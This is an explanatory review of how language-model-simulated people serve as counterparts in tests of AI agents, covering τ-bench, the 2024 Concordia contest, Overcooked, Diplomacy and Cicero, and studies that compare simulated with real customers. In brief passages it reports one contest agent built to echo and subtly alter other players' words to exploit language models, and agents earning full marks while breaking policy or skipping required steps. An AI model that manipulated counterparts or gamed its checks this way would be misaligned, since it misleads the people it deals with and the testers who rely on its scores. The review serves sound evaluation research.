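# Language-model-simulated people as counterparts in strategic tests of AI

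## What a simulated person is and what a score against one measures

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, such as by holding conversations, operating software, trading or negotiating. Much of this work involves another person, so a test must supply one, such as a customer to serve or an opponent who can walk away from a negotiation. Testers now often give these roles to a second language model instructed to behave like a human. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the fields that have adopted this practice.

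The tested agent is the AI system whose competence the tester wants to measure. A counterpart is whoever fills another role in the test, such as customer, rival, partner, negotiator or target of persuasion. A simulated person, or stand-in, is a counterpart played by a language model that has been told to act as a human. The target population is the group of real people the tester hopes to draw a conclusion about. For a shop that wants to deploy a service agent, the target population is its own customers, and stand-ins matter only as evidence about them.

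### How testers build one

A simulated person usually has four parts. A persona prompt gives the model an identity, traits and a way of talking. A hidden aim, often in the same prompt, specifies what the model should try to achieve. The running transcript lets it follow the conversation, and a stopping rule ends the exchange.

Mei Davis is one of the simulated customers in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. Her prompt gives her name and postal code, and her past orders are in the shop's database. She wants to return a water bottle and to swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages brief. The tested agent never sees her prompt. On each turn, the model playing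 her writes her next message from the prompt and the conversation so far, but it cannot see what the agent looks up in the database. The conversation ends when the model emits a fixed stop marker or the agent reaches a limit of 30 actions. Software then compares the database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent stated both amounts.

Yao and colleagues arrived at that single end state by repeatedly rewriting each prompt and running an agent against it until no ambiguity remained. Automatic scoring requires this, but it also means that Mei Davis, unlike many real customers, has made up her mind about everything that could affect the score before the conversation starts.

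Other designs use different components. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), each character in a social scene has a goal to pursue, and either a model or a human can play the role. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a more elaborate design, in which the character has a memory and the model answers three questions before every action: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? The program retrieves relevant memories for each question, and the last answer becomes the action.

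Some recent simulated people are based on a particular real person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, take a real person's past session with an AI agent and extract a profile from it: what the person wanted made, under what constraints, in what manner, and when they were satisfied. The simulated person opens with the real person's first message, then interacts with a different agent for at most 30 turns. After that message, the record of the session is only a guide, because the new agent does things the old one did not, and nobody knows how the real person would have replied.

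### Why testers use them

The most obvious reason to simulate people is cost. In τ-bench, at 2024 prices, the simulated customer cost 23 cents per retail task and the agent cost 38 cents. Real people cost far more to recruit, and they are slow.

Repeatability may matter more. A tester can send the same Mei Davis, with the same order and mood, to one agent after another, or to one agent many times. Yao and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly and found that GPT-4o, the best agent in their test, solved 61% of retail tasks on a single try but had less than a 25% chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight. To learn this from people, they would have needed eight customers per task with the same problem and preferences.

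Tests on simulated people also harm nobody. It is hard to test on real people whether an agent can talk someone out of their savings.

These advantages hold only if the simulated person leaves the task intact, and the agent's score may not show when that fails. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a benchmark that grades the simulated user separately from the agent, describes a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent still earns full marks, even though it skipped the information-gathering the task was meant to test. Developers have also begun to use simulated users in training, where such a flaw would affect the agent's behavior as well as its score.

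### A world of stand-ins: the 2024 Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the design and results of a contest hosted by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The contest used Concordia, open-source software for simulated social worlds. Its five worlds were all mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Fruit merchants haggle over prices. Workers decide whether to strike, which benefits them only if enough of them join. Two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance. Friends try to meet at the same pub, though some pubs close without warning. Contestants on a reality show play short games of trust and betrayal, with time to talk in between. Characters state in ordinary language what they are trying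 to do, and a software component called the game master determines what happens.

The 25 teams that finished wrote code around a language model rather than training one. Their code set what information to store, which questions to prompt the model with and how to choose actions. Every submission ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The organisers tested each submission in two modes. In visitor mode, one copy of the submission joined a majority of characters that the organisers had written. In resident mode, copies of the submission were the majority and the organisers' characters were the minority. The organisers based their characters, by intuition, on human types such as the naive altruist, the stubborn bargainer and the person who cooperates if others do, but no humans played.

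On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), the average agent scored 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. An entry named in2ai_megamind led the first round with a rating of 1588 on Elo, the rating system used in chess. The organisers then had the five best entries and the baseline play one another. The agents and their underlying model stayed the same, and only the opponents changed. In2ai_megamind came last of the six by Elo, below the baseline, and the entry that had been fourth won. The size of the fall is uncertain. Smith and colleagues warn that Elo is noisy when agents are close, and three other ways of counting put in2ai_megamind fourth of the six, though it lost first place under all of them.

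By the entrants' own descriptions, one team built an agent to echo and subtly alter what other players had said, in order to exploit limitations in how language models learn from a conversation. Another gave its agent a way to detect clones of itself and cooperate with them. Both ideas are sensible in a contest full of language models, but a high score that depended on either would be very little evidence of how well the agent plays with people. The contest can therefore show which code makes a small model cooperate better with characters of this kind, but not whether the entries would rank in the same order among human merchants or villagers.

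### The score and its error

The contest makes visible something that a single number hides: a score always belongs to a pair, the agent and the population it met. Write

V(agent, D) = the agent's average payoff over counterparts drawn from population D.

The payoff can be money, points, or 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. A test with stand-ins estimates V(agent, stand-ins), while the tester wants V(agent, people). The error is the difference:

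error(agent) = V(agent, stand-ins) − V(agent, people).

A positive error is called inflation, and a negative one deflation. More runs do not reduce the error, because even ten thousand conversations with stand-ins give a very precise estimate only of V(agent, stand-ins).

Often a tester only wants to know which of two agents is better. For agents A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

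V(A, stand-ins) − V(B, stand-ins) = [V(A, people) − V(B, people)] + [error(A) − error(B)].

If the stand-ins inflate both agents' scores by the same amount, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is still correct, even if the scores are wrong. Rank reversal, in which A scores higher than B against stand-ins but lower against people, requires a difference in errors larger than B's true lead, so small leads are the easiest to reverse. *GAUGE* (2026), an audit of tests that combine simulated users with a language model as judge, likewise found good agreement on the overall ranking of agents but unreliable results for near-equal ones, which are the comparisons that decide a release. Unequal errors are also hard to notice. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately made simulated users favour one agent, which shifted scores and ranks, and none of the four existing methods they tried for checking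 simulated users detected the bias.

### When the counterpart does not matter

In one class of games a strong agent needs no knowledge of its opponents. A two-player zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when she plays strategy x and her opponent plays y. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

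max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v,

where strategies may include random mixtures of moves. The number v is the value of the game. A strategy x\* that reaches the maximum on the left is a minimax strategy, and by construction u(x\*, y) is at least v for every y. An average of numbers that are all at least v is itself at least v, so V(x\*, D) ≥ v for any population D whatsoever. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against a child, a champion or a language model.

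Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this is why programs could become superhuman at chess, Go and poker by playing against themselves. But the guarantee covers only an agent that plays a minimax strategy, and beating stand-ins does not prove that it does. The agent may have learned to exploit one of their habits, and may have become exploitable itself in the process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that even in self-play, a single network can circle around the solution forever, so that only the average of its strategies over time converges.

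Outside two-player zero-sum games, the minimax guarantee loses most of its worth. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) calls zero-sum games rare and most environments mixed-motive. A player in a mixed-motive game can still compute what it can secure against the worst possible counterpart, but the answer tends to be useless. For example, a buyer can refuse every offer, so a seller can secure only the option of keeping the goods. An equilibrium strategy, one that is best if the others also play their part in the equilibrium, doesn't help either, because the seller can still lose a sale when a buyer turns down a reasonable price out of pique. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an opponent who strays from equilibrium cannot push a minimax player below v.

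Bakhtin and colleagues add a second reason. Cooperation depends on conventions, and people use only a few of the many that would work. An agent that learned to communicate by playing with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English. No amount of computing power would fix this, because self-play gives the agent no information about which conventions people use.

### An invented example

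Suppose a seller and a buyer have 100 to divide. The seller claims a share, and the buyer either accepts the rest or refuses. If the buyer refuses, both get nothing. One agent playing the seller always claims 80, and another always claims 55. The numbers are invented.

| Seller's claim | Stand-ins accept | Score against stand-ins | People accept | Score against people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
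| 80 | 0.9 | 72 | 0.4 | 32 | +40 |
| 55 | 1.0 | 55 | 0.95 | 52.25 | +2.75 |

Each score is the claim times the acceptance rate. The stand-ins accept both claims too often, which raises the hard claim's score by 40 points and the moderate claim's by less than 3. As a result, the hard seller leads by 17 points with the stand-ins, while the moderate seller leads by 20.25 with people. Claiming 80 beats claiming 55 only if buyers accept the hard claim at least 69% as often as the moderate one. The stand-ins accept it 90% as often, and people 42% as often. A stand-in can be nearly perfect on ordinary offers and still make the test rank the sellers wrongly, because its errors are on the hard claims that an aggressive agent will make.

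Stand-ins can match people on average and still lead an agent to the wrong claim. In another invented market, each buyer has a minimum share that he will accept. People's minimums are spread evenly from 10 to 50, with an average of 30, while every stand-in's minimum is exactly 30. The best claim against the stand-ins is 70, which always succeeds and earns 70. Against people, a claim of 70 succeeds half the time and earns 35 on average, and the best claim is 50, which everyone accepts. An agent tuned to the stand-ins would therefore claim too much from people, because the stand-ins vary too little.

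Stand-ins can also be too hard to persuade. If they never agree to anything, both sellers score 0, with errors of −32 and −52.25, and the test can no longer tell them apart. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports simulated negotiations in which 314 of 315 runs without a structured notebook for the negotiators ended in no agreement. Which error is worse depends on what the test is for. If a shop uses it to choose a salesman, inflated scores can get a bad one hired. If the test is meant to show whether an agent can manipulate people, deflated scores are the dangerous error because they make a capable manipulator look harmless.

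### Solvers, samplers and post-training

Andric also uses the terms "solver" and "sampler" to describe what goes wrong. A solver looks for the best move, while a sampler reproduces the spread of moves that people make, including late concessions, misjudgements and deals that fall through for no good reason. A simulated person has to be a sampler. In the invented market, a solver playing the buyer accepts 20 out of 100 every time because 20 is more than nothing, but many people would refuse it.

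Language models start out closer to samplers. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of human text, and it is penalised heavily for giving almost no probability to something that people do write. If 60% of people in some situation accept and 40% refuse, it does best by learning those proportions. Post-training then makes the model helpful and able to follow instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes post-training data as curated for the helpful, polished and structured answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer the accepting reply, a model that maximises their approval should accept every time. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the first training objective as spreading probability over everything people do, and the reward objective as concentrating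 it on one high-scoring answer.

The narrowing is large where researchers have traced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages, drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the original variety. The vocabulary stayed as varied as before or grew more varied, so a tester who skims the transcripts will see different wording and may miss that the answers agree. Switching off the model's written-out reasoning did not restore the variety. Part of the loss came from removing wrong answers, which improves an assistant, but a stand-in needs to make the mistakes that people make. Most of the loss came from the curated material rather than from the rewards that are usually blamed. A version trained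 by reward alone, with no curated examples or preference comparisons beforehand, kept 93% of the variety.

Less varied responses are not necessarily less human-like, but *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured likeness directly. The researchers assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and calculated the probability each model gave to each participant's responses. Post-trained models predicted the responses less well than the models they came from in almost every comparison. The average effects are small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Overconfidence alone does not explain the gap, because it would leave a model's most probable answer unchanged. The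 post-trained models' most probable answers had changed, and they matched the most common human response less often.

On SimBench, which compares models' predictions with the answers of whole groups of people across 20 datasets, the large post-trained models beat their base versions. Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of post-training shrank steadily as people disagreed more. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points out of 100 where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but lowered it on the most divisive questions. Strategic tests mostly involve divisive questions, since there is little reason to simulate a negotiation in which everyone would do the same thing. Hu and colleagues also asked the post-trained models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other, whereas a stand-in has to act as one buyer at a time. A model may correctly predict that 40%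 of buyers would refuse and still never refuse when it plays one.

There is little evidence for the obvious remedy, a better persona prompt. When Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results, where available, the models' predictions of that person's behavior hardly changed. Personas might still help with groups, where individual errors could cancel out. But when Hu and colleagues asked five leading models to answer as members of a specific group, on questions chosen because groups differ on them, all five scored lower than they had for the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were.

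## Overcooked and Diplomacy: agents trained with copies of themselves meet people

Unrepresentative counterparts were a problem before simulated customers. In the late 2010s, game-playing agents were usually trained by self-play, in which an agent plays many games against copies of itself and shifts toward whatever earned more. The minimax guarantee makes this safe in principle in two-player zero-sum games. In games that reward cooperation, the copies stand in for the people the agent will meet later, and researchers found they were poor substitutes when they tested the agents with people. Most of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy, and testers did not use a language model as the human in either.

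### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup they serve earns them a shared 20 points. The game has five kitchens, each difficult in a different way. One is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another a counter separates them so that neither can make soup alone.

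One type of agent learned by self-play, and another learned in a population of three agents that trained together. For a third type, the researchers recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a model on each half by behavior cloning, which means learning to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. The third type of agent trained with one model, and the researchers kept the other, the proxy human, for the test.

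The self-play agents did extremely well with their own copies, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even a plain clone paired with the same partner. The proxy's clumsiness explains only part of this, because an agent trained with the proxy scored far higher with it. The agent trained with the other clone came closer to that score than the self-play agents did.

Then 60 people played, each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent beat both rivals in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better one in the other two. Across all five, its lead over each rival was statistically significant. Tests with the proxy had correctly identified the best agent but exaggerated its lead. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone stood in the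 way, and people learned to step aside, whereas the proxy could not learn during a game. If they are right, tests with the proxy understated the self-play agents' scores more than the clone-trained agent's.

Two details weaken the comparison. Carroll and colleagues retuned their agents after the study with people and updated only the simulated scores, so the proxy and the people did not play with quite the same agents. They also discarded 41 games that were incomplete or in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). They guess that these participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to find where it would fail. Real customers do that too, and a clone trained on games between people has no examples of it in its training data.

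### Why a convention learned with a copy fails

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. This does no harm when the partner is a copy. People use both pots, so the agent would stand waiting for soup at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks can circulate clockwise or anticlockwise, and either direction works if both cooks go the same way. The self-play agents had settled on one direction for each part of the task, and when a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave up.

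In a simplified version of the ring kitchen, each cook makes a single choice of direction, and both earn 1 if they go the same way and 0 if they collide. An agent that always goes clockwise earns 1 with its copy, and so does one that always goes anticlockwise. With people, the first earns p on average and the second 1 − p, where p is the share of people who go clockwise. Self-play doesn't reveal p, and it gives the agent no reason to learn to follow a partner's lead, because the copy never goes the other way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later reported a study with people in this kitchen, in which the convention that self-play produces was the most likely fit in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

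An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how a partner's mistake affects an agent differently from an opponent's. In the competitive version, the agent assumes that its opponent will reply as well as possible, so it picks the branch where it scores 3 against the best reply. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent scores 7. In the cooperative version, the agent picks the branch that gives 8 if its partner makes the best move. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

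The clone may have helped in training only because it was erratic, not because it behaved like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave it more weight in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents would arrive at different conventions, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a finished version of each. They then trained a final agent to cook with all 96. It never saw human data, yet it outscored an agent trained with a clone, both with a proxy human and with 114 people. When the untrained and half-trained partners were left out of training, deliveries with the proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game, and the score with people also fell sharply. For training, at least, variety among the partners seems to have mattered more than a close resemblance to people.

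### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, including a rival's, but the support works only if it matches that move exactly. The "no-press" version bans messages, so players can signal their intentions only through moves. If nobody wins, a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' centre counts. Seven equally strong players therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%.

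Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone, starting from random moves. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games with top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. These players did not find its weaknesses, but an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 86% of the time even against its most robust version, so DORA was not playing a minimax strategy.

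The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, and then one SearchBot among six copies of DORA. An agent playing six copies of itself must average 14.3% by symmetry, which gives the remaining entries in the table.

| Average score | Among six DORAs | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
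| DORA | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | 1.1% | 14.3% |

The agents' ranking reverses with the other players, since DORA does much better than SearchBot among DORAs but somewhat worse among SearchBots. The effect also appears without human data. When the researchers trained a second DORA by the same method with a different random seed, each version scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other.

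Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to conventions. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they must agree on who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works, but a mixture of the two fails. The seven-player game is also zero-sum, but the minimax guarantee does not hold with more than two players. Results also depend heavily on where self-play starts. An agent that started from networks trained on human games, and kept using them to propose moves, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

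### A penalty for departing from human play

Pure imitation has its own weakness, since a clone copies people's mistakes and tends to play worse than they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combined imitation with planning by having each player i maximise

U(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's strategy, a probability for each possible set of orders. The other players' strategies are π₋ᵢ, and u is the player's expected payoff. The anchor τᵢ is the strategy of a clone trained on human games. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of πᵢ(a) · log[πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)]. It is zero when the player acts exactly like the clone, and it grows as the player favors moves that people seldom make. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

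If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B's expected payoff is 0.05 higher, the player chooses B 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.01. A move to which the clone gives zero probability is never chosen, however good it is. With λ = 0.1, this kind of planning predicted human moves in 226 Diplomacy games as accurately as the clone and played much better.

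In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built the penalty into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. While planning, it treats every player as drawn from a mixture of types, some with a high λ and some with a low one, but it chooses its own moves with a very low λ. In the previous section's terms, it is close to a solver that models the other players as samplers. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and two other agents, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best reply to the human clone. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was.

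| Agent | Among assorted bots | Among people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (larger penalties in training) | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (smaller penalties allowed) | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

Games among bots ranked the agents in nearly the same order as games with people. Only the top two swapped places, and the gap between them is well within the margin of error. BRBot trails Diplodocus by about ten points among bots but by only three or four among people. The standard errors with people are three to four points, so the results don't establish whether that lead is real, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest there is reason to expect a lead, because the clone makes more bad blunders than people do and an agent that trains only against the clone will overfit to it. Of the agents in these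 experiments, BRBot comes closest to being tuned to its stand-ins, yet it still did respectably against people, presumably because its stand-ins came from human games.

Even with the penalty, Diplodocus still played differently from people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls that it often abandoned areas people would consider vital to push into ones that were easier to defend.

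### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players can send private messages and may lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described Cicero, an agent for this full game. A language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games wrote Cicero's messages, and a planner chose its moves. The planner predicted the other players' moves with the same penalised objective, but the anchor now also depended on their messages. In one position Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. The planner estimated an 85% chance of an English retreat when England agreed, and about a 90% chance of an attack when England replied with hostility.

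Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The site had a general notice about AI research, but nobody told the players that they faced an AI in these games. They were therefore not tempted to test how the AI would react. Such testing seems to have spoiled some of the Overcooked data.

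Cicero's league result is good evidence that it could win against people, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most of its games but concluded that it had not mastered persuasion. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) summarizes the 2024 paper as crediting Cicero's success mainly to strategy.

The model of human play inside Diplodocus and Cicero was also a useful stand-in for people. It had learned from records of human games, and the researchers then tested the finished agents with people. For Cicero, the stand-in matched those people unusually closely because the training games and the league games both came from webDiplomacy.net. A language model told to act as a shop's customer usually hasn't learned from records of that shop's customers.

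### Human proxies since then

Overcooked became a standard test, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study play with unfamiliar partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). According to *ZSC-Eval* (2023), proxies like those Carroll and colleagues introduced are the most widely used test partners, although they do not represent the diversity of people. They are also trained on very little data. Zhang and colleagues still use the 2019 recordings, and the proxy they use to evaluate agents is trained on five recorded games per kitchen, or three in one case.

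Later work has found several things that such tests can miss, including people's tastes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. An agent trained with score-maximising partners ruins this plan. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a person leaves plates on several counters, the trained agents from 2019, including the one trained with a human clone, stand in corners or pick up and put down the same onion.

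Some researchers have tried to build better proxies. For the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers proxies that play at a high level and still cooperate well with ordinary clones, which play poorly on their own. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) proposes a richer imitation of people for Overcooked and reports that it scored 151.8 points in the cramped kitchen, compared with 115.8 for an ordinary clone. But the partner in that test was another proxy, so the scores measure how well proxies cooperate with each other. Some Diplomacy research also uses bots in place of people. *DipLLM* (2025) tests its agent in games where copies of one bot, such as Cicero, play the other six powers.

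When researchers also tested their agents with people, the agent that did best with the proxies usually did best with people too. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six types of agent in two kitchens, and the same type came first with both proxies and people, as had happened in studies from 2019 and 2021. In all three studies, however, the winner was the team's own new method and won clearly, so the results are weak evidence of how well proxies rank agents that perform similarly. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly how well rankings from synthetic partners predict coordination with people, and announces a 100-participant study to test this for its own four agents.

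## Customer service: the same tasks with simulated and real customers

In 2026, two research teams tested service agents with real people in place of the usual simulated customers. Both used tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, and each kept the agent the same when changing the customer, so their results directly show how much the choice of customer matters.

### A task in τ-bench

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The customer follows her hidden prompt, and the agent has a policy document and a set of functions for reading and changing the company's database. In the shop there are 15 functions, seven of which change something, for example by cancelling an order or correcting an address. The policy requires the agent to confirm who the customer is, to describe any change and get a "yes" before making it, and to allow only one return or exchange per delivered order.

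Under the last rule, Mei Davis can have the return or the exchange but not both. The agent must work out that returning the bottle saves her more ($54.04) than the exchange ($41.64), and then process the return. The final check does not cover whether she agreed to the return, so an agent can break the policy and still get full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

Mei Davis is more like the second cook in Overcooked than a chess opponent, because she and the agent mostly want the same thing. The difficulty is that each knows something the other doesn't. Their interests conflict when the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, notes that such conversations can also be competitive, for example when a customer negotiates a subscription. In most tasks, though, the agent's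 job is to get the right information from the customer.

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail conversations to look for mistakes by their simulated customers. They blamed four of the failures on typos or ambiguities in the instructions and the rest on the agent. In failed airline conversations, the simulated customer was at fault at most 4% of the time. Barres and colleagues, who reviewed successes as well as failures, found that the simulated customer had made an error in 40% of retail and 47% of airline conversations. The error made the task impossible in 12% of retail and 13% of airline conversations.

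Reviewing only failed conversations reveals the simulated customer's errors only when they lower the agent's score. If the simulated customer is so helpful that a poor agent succeeds, reviewers never see the conversation. Even a review of every conversation will miss this problem if reviewers check only whether the simulated customer followed its instructions, because it can follow them exactly and still behave unlike any real airline customer. To find such errors, testers need to compare simulated customers with real people.

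### 451 people in the customer's seat

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. They read the customer's instruction in a side panel, acted as the customer in a chat with the agent, and typed a stop command when they thought they had finished. The agent, GPT-5.2, handled the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. Four were models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, and 27 were general-purpose models.

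The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating customers, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. Simulation can therefore inflate the success rate by as much as 14 points, though that is the largest gap among many simulators and is not typical. The success rate with people has a standard error of about two points, so chance does not explain a gap that large.

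The people wrote very differently from the models. About 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Words such as "please" or "sorry" appeared in 15% of the people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, put almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message as the people did.

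In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postal code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed only a name and a postal code. When the lookup failed, he tried a username instead, and later he said he was not sure which order it was. He needed eight messages, while GPT-4o needed three in the same role. It gave the name and postal code in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method all at once.

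Real customers also object more than simulated ones. In an airline task, the agent opened a reservation that did not match the trip, and the person bluntly told it more than once that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right reservation and told the agent to add three bags to one that didn't match. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach or its request in 19% of messages, compared with 8% for people, and simulators in general made fewer accusations than people did. These counts come from word lists applied to every message, so they measure how often people sound annoyed, not how they react to a particular mistake.

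Zhou and colleagues say that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. That is a reasonable reading, but their study only observed helpful behaviour and higher success together, and didn't vary one to see its effect on the other. *GAUGE* provides some of the missing evidence. Its 12 versions of an agent averaged a score of 0.47 with cooperative simulated retail customers, the default, and 0.27 when the customers varied in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness. The customer's manner can evidently change the score a great deal. But no people took part, so the experiment can't show which figure is closer to what the agents would score with real customers.

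With all four specially trained models, the agent succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak grasp of complicated instructions, and some of the models' behaviour supports that explanation. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. An agent that fails with such a customer has not faced the difficulty that real customers pose, so success rates alone don't show whether a simulator is realistic. A simulator could also match the success rate with people by accident, if it were too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others.

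### Putting a number on realism

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. It is the plain average of six parts. Four concern behaviour: style of communication, how the customer gives out information, how she asks for or offers clarification, and how she reacts when things go wrong. Each of these four averages several measures, such as the share of short messages. If the simulator's value on a measure is M and the human value is H, the score for that measure is

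100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 when the GPT-4o and human percentages are equal. GPT-4o scores 6.7 on short messages, which make up 1% of its messages and 29% of human ones. It scores 47.6 on polite messages, which make up 49% of its messages and 15.3% of human ones.

The fifth part compares people's ratings of the agent, from a survey after each conversation, with the simulators' ratings on the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed, by 55% of the length of the scale, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

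The sixth part is the one that bears most directly on a benchmark score. Testers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and compare success rates within each group:

outcome calibration error = Σ over groups g of w(g) · |s(g, stand-ins) − s(g, people)|,

where s is the agent's success rate in the group and w is the group's share of the tasks or conversations. The index counts 100 minus this error in percentage points. Because the formula takes absolute values, inflation in one group does not cancel deflation in another. If stand-ins make easy tasks look 20 points too easy and hard tasks 20 points too hard, and the groups are equally large, the average score is exactly right and the outcome calibration error is 20 points.

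The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared one group of participants with the others. Greater capability did not make a model a more realistic customer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that later simulators have reached about 80 on a version of the index without the survey.

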